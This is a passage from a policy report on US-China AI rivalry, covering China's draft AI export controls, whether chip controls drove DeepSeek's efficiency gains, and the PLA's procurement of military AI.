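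Under China's draft rules, according to Rong Zhihui (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best. Washington's abandoned three-tier plan of January 2025 also set its threshold for controlling trained models at 10^26 operations. That plan exempted open-weight models, and the Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public. Rong therefore expects the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to be exempt, although both exceed 2 trillion parameters, and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 to need a licence.

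The resemblance is partly deliberate. A MOFCOM spokesperson cited "international practice" and the controls of other major economies, but insisted that the revision targeted no particular country. The trade scholar Cui Fan told Global Times that some countries restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over technology, and that the catalogue would stop them "cherry-picking" the best of it (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

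Beijing also had its own reason for the new controls, which cover transfers of ownership to foreigners. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators began an investigation within two weeks and blocked the sale in April 2026. Rong thinks the case did much to bring about the controls. Friendlier US policy would not have removed this motive and might have strengthened it by making it easier for American companies to buy Chinese ones.

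The draft is also narrower than many people had expected. In July, Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The October draft lets foreigners use Chinese models through apps and websites, and lets developers build on them through paid connections. Graylin reports that such customers provide a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue, so Beijing had a commercial reason not to restrict them. Beijing copied the form of the American controls and some of their numbers, but much of what it is protecting is Chinese industry.

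### What lasting effects mean for American policy

American pressure may have increased China's effort even if removing that pressure now would barely reduce it. In Richardson's equation, k is how strongly China reacts to American effort and g is China's own ambition. The reactive China (k = 0.5, g = 1) raises its effort from 2 to 3 when America's rises from 2 to 4. Suppose China then comes to want most of that increase for its own reasons, because it now has new factories, customers and officials whose careers depend on the work, so that k falls to 0.1 and g rises to 2.6. China's effort is still 3, but if America's returns to 2, China's falls by only 0.2, to 2.8.

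In this example, it would be wrong to conclude from the removal alone that China had always been self-driven and that the pressure had done no harm. It would also be wrong to expect, from the increase alone, that restraint would undo it. The chip industry resembles the example closely enough to make both inferences unsafe there too.

Once a control has provoked China, the case for keeping it can be stronger than the case for imposing it was, because lifting it gives China useful chips without restoring much restraint. Beijing's import limits keep out many of those chips, but they also reduce the restraint that lifting the control could restore.

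U.S. restraint should achieve more where China has not yet adapted to chip controls. Chinese laboratories still prefer to train on Nvidia chips abroad, and the November 2026 rule threatens their access to them. If Washington blocks that access until the laboratories have rebuilt their training around Huawei's chips, restoring it later may change very little.

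## Whether chip scarcity made Chinese AI models more efficient

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek had reported that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. A popular explanation for the low cost was that American export controls had backfired, because keeping the best chips from Chinese laboratories had forced them to invent cheaper methods that needed fewer chips. If that is right, some of China's AI capability exists only because the United States tried to hold it back.

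DeepSeek has published enough technical detail to check this. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with the October 2022 export controls. The H800 did the arithmetic used in AI as fast as the unrestricted H100, but it could exchange data with the other chips in its server at only 400 gigabytes a second, compared with the H100's 900 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). The United States banned its sale to China in October 2023, so Chinese companies could buy it legally for less than a year.

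### How DeepSeek saved computing power

The largest saving comes from an architecture called mixture-of-experts. An ordinary "dense" language model uses all its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to process every token. In most layers of DeepSeek's V3, a router picks eight of 256 small networks, called experts, for each token, and one more expert processes every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about one in eighteen, for each token. This greatly reduces the number of operations, but the chips still have to store all 671 billion parameters, and each token's data has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts.

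Another technique reduces the memory needed to run the model. A model stores some numbers for each earlier token, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation before every new word. DeepSeek compresses this cache. In May 2024 it reported that its V2 model needed 93.3% less memory for the cache than its previous large model. V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 516. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, that comes to about 9 gigabytes for V3 and 66 for Llama. An H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Llama's cache would take up most of it, before counting the model itself.

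DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and a chip can in theory multiply them twice as fast, but rounding errors build up. When DeepSeek's engineers multiplied two large random matrices this way, the error reached nearly 2%. They reduced it by scaling numbers in small groups, so that one extreme value could not make all the others less precise, and by regularly moving running totals to a more precise part of the chip. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

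The remaining problem was the traffic between chips. Sending tokens to their experts took about as long as computing on them. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe that lets a chip compute on one batch of data while another is in transit, which ideally halves the total time. To limit traffic, DeepSeek also sent each token to no more than four servers. It avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting every layer among several chips, because the chips then have to exchange partial results constantly. Even so, up to 20 of each H800's 132 processing units had to handle traffic instead of training the model.

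### What V3 cost, and what the figure leaves out

A standard approximation is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For V3, that gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion. The approximation leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which probably explains most of the difference. All these figures come from DeepSeek, but they are consistent with one another, and anyone can download V3 and count its parameters.

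A comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on H100s and released in July 2024, makes the source of the saving clearer. Zhao and colleagues estimated the operations per token, and Meta published the chip-hours it used.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 250 billion | 2,448 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Chip-hours | 2.7 million | 30.8 million |
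| Implied operations per chip per second | 386 trillion | 344 trillion |

Training Llama took more than eleven times as many chip-hours as training V3, although V3 did better on most of DeepSeek's tests. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first row. DeepSeek's chips did only about 12% more work per second than Meta's, so more efficient use of the hardware explains little of the gap. The scheduling still mattered, because mixture-of-experts creates so much traffic between chips that DeepSeek would otherwise have lost much of what it gained from the architecture.

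The $5.6 million figure is V3's total training time, 2.788 million chip-hours, multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says this excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of the cluster. The cluster's 2,048 chips would cost $61 million at an illustrative $30,000 each, and V3 occupied them for only about 57 days. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent, plus experiments with a smaller model on older A100 chips. Investors who compared the $5.6 million with an American laboratory's annual budget were comparing the cost of one successful training run with everything a company spends in a year.

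### How much of this the controls caused

Some of DeepSeek's choices closely matched the restricted chip's limits. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's slow links made it inefficient. They also designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips but deployed it with just over two thousand, citing "policy and regulatory constraints".

They also list the four-server limit as an adaptation to the H800, but this is less convincing. The limit reduces traffic on the slower network between servers by making more use of the fast links inside each one. On the H800, those links were four times as fast as the network in each direction. On the unrestricted H100, they would have been nine times as fast, so the limit should have been even more attractive there.

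The techniques that saved the most have less to do with the H800. Mixture-of-experts makes traffic between chips heavier, so a laboratory worried only about slow links would have avoided it. Google had used the architecture in 2020 (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, 2025). In late 2023 the French company Mistral released Mixtral, which uses 13 of its 46.7 billion parameters per token (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025). Neither company was subject to the chip controls. The H100 also has the same 8-bit circuits as the H800, with the same rounding problem.

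The H800 had as much memory as the H100, and Washington did not restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory to China until December 2024, seven months after DeepSeek released V2. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to compress the cache, because doing so made inference cheaper and let it charge the low prices that set off China's price war in May 2024.

The broader claim that the controls limited how many chips DeepSeek could get, whatever their kind, is harder to dismiss. Such a limit would have made any saving more valuable. But Alibaba, under the same controls, chose a dense design for Qwen2.5-72B, which needed 394 billion operations per token. That is far more than V3 needed, although V3 had about nine times as many parameters. Alibaba had much larger clusters than DeepSeek, so a shortage of chips may still explain the difference. A small company can also be short of chips because it lacks money,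 though, and Zhao and colleagues present cost as the obstacle facing start-ups such as DeepSeek and Mistral.

DeepSeek's own history also suggests that its engineers would have economised anyway. In 2021 its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, began building a cluster of about 10,000 A100 chips, which Washington did not restrict until the following year. To save money, the engineers chose a version of the chip with slow connections, of the kind American policy later imposed, and wrote software to compensate. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), their paper on the cluster, reports performance close to that of Nvidia's own servers at about half the cost.

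Efficiency was also improving quickly everywhere. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The estimate uses models from 2012 to 2023, and nearly all of that period came before the controls. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. V3 came out 21 months later. At the estimated rate, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen by a factor of 2^(21/8), or about six, to 3.4 × 10^24 operations, almost exactly what V3 used.

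The match is partly luck. V3 was clearly better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek probably beat the trend, but the trend itself is too uncertain to say by how much. Averaging the ten best-fitting models gives a halving time anywhere from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that he estimated China's best laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. DeepSeek's V3 model probably closed much of that gap five months later, but if scarcity alone made laboratories efficient, the gap should already have been smaller when Liang spoke, after nearly two years of export controls.

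The controls probably led DeepSeek to do some of its hardware engineering and may have hastened the rest. Most of V3's savings came from an architecture that other companies were already using, and DeepSeek had good reasons to adopt it regardless of American policy.

### Learning from American models

Developers can also make models more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This costs much less than working out how to produce such answers from scratch, because another developer has already paid for that work. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, and Anthropic later accused DeepSeek of doing the same with its own.

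DeepSeek has partly answered the charge, writing in its R1 paper that V3's initial training data came only from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek says it did not include such answers intentionally. The denial concerns initial training, but distillation is often most useful later, when a developer teaches a model how to respond.

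The experimental model R1-Zero is stronger evidence that DeepSeek could make progress without a teacher. DeepSeek started from V3's base model, gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers without providing worked solutions to imitate. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips.

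DeepSeek had the advantage of following OpenAI, which released o1, a model that reasons at length, in September 2024. DeepSeek therefore knew that such a model was possible before it published R1, and a follower can skip many experiments that a leader has to run. Chip scarcity makes it more tempting to use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But distillation saves computing power only as long as someone else keeps training better models, so it helps a laboratory catch up much more than it helps it get ahead.

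### DeepSeek V4, Kimi and the remaining gap

By 2026 DeepSeek had made its models more efficient again. Its V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). With a million tokens in its context, it needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2, an earlier model, needed.

Despite these gains, DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train V4-Pro as it had used for V3. It trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and the same approximation as before gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 operations.

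V4 also depends less on the links between chips that the 2022 controls targeted. DeepSeek calculates that one gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to support 6.1 trillion operations per second, and advises chipmakers that speed beyond this ratio brings diminishing returns. But the October 2023 US rule had already dropped the test for link speed and restricted chips by their computing performance, which better scheduling cannot replace.

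Huawei's chips may be a way around that restriction. DeepSeek tested V4's communication method on Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips and reports that ordinary inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with a good conventional method. The tests covered running a finished model and generating samples for further training, so they do not show that Huawei's chips could have trained V4 from scratch.

Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai in mid-2026 that Huawei's processors were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Huawei compensates by linking many of them together, up to 8,192 in its new Atlas 950 system. This helps with training but reduces the cost of each token the finished model produces much less. Laboratories also lose engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips, so some of the ingenuity that people credit to scarcity goes into making worse hardware usable.

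The most capable Chinese open-weight models are nevertheless close to the American frontier. DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails it by about three to six months, based on reasoning tests on which V4 scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. On public tests of AI agents, DeepSeek found that V4 performed about as well as Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and slightly worse than the best closed models.

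A lag of a few months measures how long Chinese companies take to match a result that someone else has already achieved, and distillation and Nvidia chips rented abroad both help them do it. The lag is weak evidence of how many customers they can serve once they have caught up, so a short one does not mean that the controls have failed.

### Why efficiency does not cancel a shortage

Suppose an American laboratory has five times as much compute as a Chinese one, and a new method lets both do three times as much with each chip. The American laboratory can still do five times as much, because the method helps both equally. The Chinese laboratory can close the gap only with methods that its rival lacks. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a fivefold shortage is equivalent to about 19 months of progress. The Chinese laboratory would have to keep its methods that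 far ahead to make up for the shortage, which is harder for DeepSeek because it publishes its methods.

A shared method may even help the richer laboratory more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains from better methods depend on the size of the training run. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer accounts for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. Another estimate had put ten years of progress at 22,000-fold, but for a tiny run of 10^16 operations the gain could be only about 20-fold. This shows that the same discovery can be worth different amounts to different laboratories, but not how much Chinese laboratories lose, because they train at vastly larger scales than that.

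Finding better methods also takes compute. Zhao and colleagues say they tested their techniques mainly on small models, because thorough full-size trials would have been too expensive, and then combined the techniques in a single large run. A lab with more chips can try more ideas at full size and find out sooner which ones work.

Cheaper tokens also lead people to use more of them. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, and agents may work for hours on a single task. V4 uses 73% fewer operations per token, but a job that takes four times as many tokens would still need slightly more operations in total. Better hardware would speed up the same model further. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the network they used limits V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user, while one of Nvidia's newer systems would raise that theoretical limit to about 1,200.

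Liang was more direct in his 2024 interview, saying that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. V2 had cut the cache by 93.3% two months earlier, so he already knew how much efficiency could achieve.

If Washington lifted the controls, Chinese laboratories would apply the methods they had already learned to more and better chips. V4 suggests that they would use the extra capacity to train larger models. Lifting the controls could therefore speed up Chinese AI even while reducing the pressure to economise.

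## Military AI and the response to US defence plans

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides its modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization, a priority since the 1980s, has given units modern vehicles and weapons. Informatization, which began in the 1990s, links those units through sensors, networks and data. In the third phase, "intelligentization", AI would sort the data, advise commanders and run large numbers of unmanned weapons. Some Chinese strategists expect machines to eventually do most of the fighting.

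The Chinese government first mentioned intelligentization in its May 2015 defence white paper, as Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy point out in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021). In 2017 Xi told the PLA to speed it up, according to CSET. In its 2019 white paper, the government said intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon", warned that the PLA could fall a technological generation behind, and accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority.

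According to the Pentagon, as cited in *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the PLA's core operational concept is now "multi-domain precision warfare", in which AI helps to find weak points in an enemy's networks and direct strikes at them. The concept requires fast sensors, good data and reliable software, but not AGI.

### The Third Offset and AlphaGo

In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, launched what became the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to restore American military superiority with AI, robotics and autonomous systems. The first two offsets were nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision weapons and stealth in the 1970s. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* shows that PLA researchers followed the new strategy closely. The PLA had fallen behind when information technology transformed the American military, and its leaders feared a second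 "generational gap".

PLA writers borrowed a good deal from the Americans. They analysed Deep Green, a Pentagon research project of the mid-2000s that aimed to predict how a battle might develop and suggest options to the commander. They also adopted the American distinction between a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and one "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. Kania found that the PLA's research priorities matched the Pentagon's fairly closely, although the PLA emphasised war-gaming and command more.

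AlphaGo contributed to that emphasis. Its victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 led to high-level PLA seminars, and influential strategists took it as proof that a machine could do the kind of planning commanders do. But the match came ten months after the 2015 white paper, so the PLA cannot have got the idea of intelligentized warfare from it.

The Third Offset came early enough to have prompted China's work on military AI, and it fits the spiral critique much better than AlphaGo because the Pentagon aimed it partly at China. But it was also a reaction to China, since American planners were worried about the missiles, submarines and sensors that China had been acquiring to keep US forces away from its coast. Which country appears to be responding to the other therefore depends on whether the history starts in the 1990s, with that buildup, or in 2014, with the Third Offset.

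### Aims that predate the AI rivalry

China's leaders have wanted control of Taiwan since 1949. In the 1990s the PLA began to develop "trump card" weapons against vulnerable parts of the American military, and Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, asked for weapons "the enemy is most fearful of". Kania expected the PLA to use AI in the same way, for example by sending swarms of drones to overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences. She observes in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) that China's supposedly intelligent weapons had so far built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles.

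These aims still dominate. According to the preface of the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), which Small Wars Journal reproduces, China's military focuses on the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula and includes Taiwan. Breaking Defense (2025) reports the Pentagon's finding that in 2024 China tested essential parts of its options for invading Taiwan, including strikes on US forces in the Pacific.

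The PLA also wants AI to make up for its own weaknesses. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has to use simulations in place of combat experience. Its senior commanders distrust their subordinates and often bypass the officers in between to direct small units themselves. Probasco and colleagues think this distrust gives the PLA a particular interest in decision-support systems, which recommend targets or courses of action. It would have that interest even if the Pentagon had never bought any AI. The same distrust could also slow adoption, since commanders who are unwilling to delegate to their officers may not want to delegate to software.

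China's military AI can therefore depend heavily on the United States without depending much on American AI policy. In Richardson's equation, American effort, y, can be split into the AI programmes the Pentagon pursues and the forces it keeps in the western Pacific. Suppose both equal 2, China reacts to the AI with a strength of 0.1 and to the forces with a strength of 0.5, its own ambition is 0.8, and a is 1. China's effort then settles at

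0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 = 2

In this example, which uses invented numbers, China's effort would fall only to 1.8 if the Pentagon gave up military AI, but to 1 if the United States withdrew its forces. Supporters and critics of a lead-then-share strategy are arguing about US military AI, while most of what worries Chinese commanders is the presence of US forces.

### What the PLA tries to buy

Procurement records give some idea of which American strengths the PLA has in mind. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick these out of a larger collection, then read a large subset by hand. They noticed that the PLA was persistently interested in finding American ships and submarines and in countering American satellites. One typical group of requests is for AI that can recognise a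 submarine in noisy sonar data. The PLA would have just as much difficulty finding American submarines if the Pentagon had no AI.

Other Chinese work does respond to newer American programmes. Fedasiuk and colleagues describe Chinese research on jamming LOCUST and Gremlins, two American drone-swarm projects, and interest in attacking the "combat cloud" through which US forces share data. Breaking Defense's *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept* (2021) presents China's purchases as a response to such plans. More American military AI would give the PLA more such targets. But the PLA is also copying the American networks it hopes to attack, so it probably wants its own for more than countering them.

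*Harnessed Lightning* provides the only breakdown of contracts by use. Fedasiuk and colleagues searched 18,354 public equipment contracts that PLA units and state arms companies awarded between April and November 2020. They found 523 that matched at least one of 14 keywords, such as "unmanned" and "algorithm". They discarded 180 that had little to do with AI, which left 343, or 1.9% of the total.

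| Use | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% |
| Other | 41 | 12% |

Vehicles (mostly drones), sensing and logistics make up almost two-thirds of the contracts. Command has one of the smallest shares, even though the PLA writes about it a lot. However, the most important command systems are probably secret.

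Fedasiuk and colleagues estimate that the PLA spends at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, which is 1.9% of its equipment budget of about $86 billion. They call this a floor because it leaves out secret projects. But the calculation assumes that AI's share of contracts equals its share of spending, and the AI contracts averaged only $240,000, so the true figure could be lower. They also judge that China spends about as much as the United States. Estimates for the Pentagon in 2020 ranged from $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. The Chinese figure includes drones, so it is fairer to compare it with the American total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which puts the PLA somewhat behind.

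McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The number for May to December rose by a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. These numbers cannot be compared with the 343 from 2020 to show that the export controls of 2022 increased buying, because the two studies define AI differently and search different sets of records.

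### General-purpose models and foreign chips

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of PLA purchases that involve general-purpose models such as DeepSeek's. The 2020 study has no category for them. Probasco and colleagues declined to count requests by technique because many are vague and others combine several techniques.

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. As a rough estimate, DeepSeek appeared in fewer than 3% of the PLA's AI-related requests in that period. This assumes that "dozens" means 60 and that the PLA was still publishing such requests at its 2023–24 rate of about 2,250 every six months. The share for all general-purpose models must be higher, since some requests name a different model or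 none. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that in the smaller set of tenders Reuters saw, a dozen from 2025 indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) cites requests for DeepSeek to translate documents, analyse flight paths, control groups of unmanned vehicles and support "psychological attack". Recorded Future (2025) describes PLA patent applications for generative AI that would help with intelligence reports and satellite images. This activity is recent, and the PLA appears to be using finished models from companies rather than training its own frontier models.

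The PLA's requests for chips suggest the same thing. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to run research with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, far fewer chips than DeepSeek had needed to train V3. McFaul and Bresnick know of hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026, but cannot say how much of it the PLA obtained or used. Many of the other documents they read require domestic technology, and BusinessWorld reports that Reuters found demand for Huawei's chips among PLA affiliates. But in July 2025, as Beijing was raising doubts about the H20's security, another request specified a server with H20s, so the preference for domestic chips is evidently not absolute.

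Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. An American slowdown at the frontier would therefore deprive the PLA of some help, whatever its effect on Chinese motives.

Very little of this looks like a military race for AGI. The PLA's requests are mostly for small projects, often with deadlines of three to six months. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul wrote in Foreign Affairs that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs". Secret programmes could look different, since the PLA is unlikely to put a project to build superintelligence out to public tender.

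### Military-civil fusion and the Entity List

Private companies make much of the AI the PLA wants, so it needs ways to buy from them. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and Xi later made it a national strategy for also moving technology from civilian companies and universities to the armed forces. In 2017 he took charge of a Communist Party commission to oversee it. The government now uses the phrase less in public, but McFaul and colleagues think its goals have not changed.

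Military-civil fusion appears to have had some success. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two AI contracts in 2023 and 2024, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. Their contracts averaged about $170,000, while those of state-owned companies averaged about $747,000. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy caused private firms to take part. The PLA may just have wanted products that state arms makers did not sell.

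American officials treat any sale to a Chinese technology company as a potential sale to the PLA because of military-civil fusion. The Commerce Department cited this policy and evidence of SMIC's dealings with the Chinese arms industry when it put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. Two years later it listed the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, which belongs to a state arms company, over its work on AI chips for military modernisation. The department had different grounds for other AI listings, such as those of SenseTime, Megvii and the speech-recognition company iFlytek in 2019, which were over Xinjiang.

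Critics of the listings suspect that being listed pushes companies towards the military. This is plausible, because a listed company loses American suppliers and often foreign customers, so it relies more on domestic state buyers and has less of a foreign reputation to protect. But fear of being listed could also make a company refuse military work.

In the cases with clear dates, the military tie came before the US listing. iFlytek obtained a licence to do business with the PLA in 2014, five years before the United States listed it. The Shenyang Institute of Automation won a contract to supply the Chinese air force with "self-flying machinery" in 2020 and was listed in 2022. The listings could still have deepened these existing ties.

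iFlytek is the best candidate for that. It reportedly sold its stake in a subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the new owners. iFlytek Digital then won 20 PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, more than any other company without declared state ownership. The listing may have driven the business towards the PLA, or the executives may have wanted to keep military work away from a company that still had foreign partners. Or perhaps the PLA just needed more speech recognition. Without the company's military sales before 2019, there is no way to choose between these explanations.

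American blacklisting cannot be the main reason that private companies supply the PLA, because most suppliers were never listed. Only 8% of the 273 suppliers that Fedasiuk and colleagues identified in 2020 appeared by name on any of three main American blacklists. To show that blacklisting deepens military ties, researchers would need to compare listed companies with similar unlisted ones from several years before the listings to several years after. CSET's records are poorly suited to this comparison because they cover eight months of 2020 and then resume in 2023. Military contracts may also be too small to attract the largest companies. The AI contracts with published values in 2023 and 2024 were worth $535.5 million in total, far too little to replace what Huawei lost.

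### Human control of nuclear weapons and other decisions

Military competition has not stopped the United States and China from accepting a limit on AI. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had publicly committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022, but China had not. China had also suspended arms control talks with the United States four months before the Lima meeting, over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so some agreement is possible even when relations are bad.

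The promise is weak evidence of Chinese restraint, however, because China gave up little by making it. The Communist Party keeps nuclear forces under tight central control and would have little wish to let a machine decide on a launch, whatever the United States did. Neither government can verify the other's promise, which also does not specify how far AI may shape the warnings and advice on which a leader acts. China has meanwhile refused limits that would constrain it more. In 2025 the Pentagon put the number of Chinese nuclear warheads in the low 600s and saw "no appetite" in Beijing for arms control talks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

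China's position on conventional weapons is similar. Its diplomats have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but define them so narrowly that, as Fedasiuk and colleagues note, the PLA could still develop weapons that find and attack people on their own. Some PLA officers do seem worried. In 2021, responding to reports that a Turkish drone had attacked people in Libya without human direction, three PLA researchers warned of a serious challenge to international humanitarian law. Others argue that war will become too fast for humans to keep up.

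The PLA would find it harder to hold back on decision-support systems, because it wants them to compensate for its officers' shortcomings. These systems could also cause a crisis without controlling a weapon, for instance by misclassifying an American exercise as preparation for an attack. Probasco and colleagues doubt that the two countries will make binding commitments on such systems, but think that talks could eventually produce minimum technical standards.

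## How Chinese intentions can be inferred from limited sources

China's leaders discuss policy in private and publish only their conclusions, so outsiders can count the country's chip purchases and patents but must infer the reasons for them. The leaders have published very little about AI. The Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party, held a study session on AI in 2018 and did not hold another until April 2025. The state media summary of the 2025 session appears in English in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, calls the summary one of "precious few" direct statements by Xi about AI.

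At lower levels, censorship shapes what people write, often because they cut risky material before any official sees it. If a Chinese article about AI never mentions the United States, the author may not care about the rivalry or may not dare to discuss it.

Foreign researchers have also lost access to some of their usual sources. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign universities from its dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. This makes trends harder to interpret, because a drop in the number of documents researchers find may reflect lost access rather than less publishing.

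Speakers often address several audiences at once. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI. He may have meant it, or he may have wanted to avoid alarming Americans. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies published a pledge on AI *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security, so each audience could read its own concerns into the pledge. A researcher at the Carnegie Endowment saw it as a sign of surprising consensus with Western developers about preventing catastrophe. But China Media Project points out that ten of the seventeen also contributed to national standards for AI *anquan*, which list violations of "core socialist values" first among 31 risks.

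### How much authority each source has

| Source, most authoritative first | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo readouts | Priorities the top leaders want officials to follow | Their disagreements, reasons and budgets |
| State Council documents and five-year plans | Targets and tasks for the whole government | Whether anyone will carry them out |
| Signed articles in Party journals | Arguments the Party is willing to publish | Leaders' own views, unless a leader signed the article |
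| Ministry notices | How officials interpret a slogan, and which projects they will support | What the leaders originally meant |
| State media | The explanation officials want the public to hear | Private deliberation |
| Scholars | The range of permitted debate | Government policy |
| Company statements | Founders' ambitions and their pitch to investors | The state's intentions |

The most authoritative sources tend to be the vaguest. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* takes the April 2025 readout as evidence that China cares about adopting AI widely and not about reaching AGI, because the headline called for an "application-oriented" approach. Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation takes the same readout as a tacit endorsement of AGI, because Xi also told the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI. The readout contains both phrases and does not give either one priority. A ministry notice has much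 less authority but may contain numbers and deadlines, which can help explain what a vague phrase from senior leaders means in practice.

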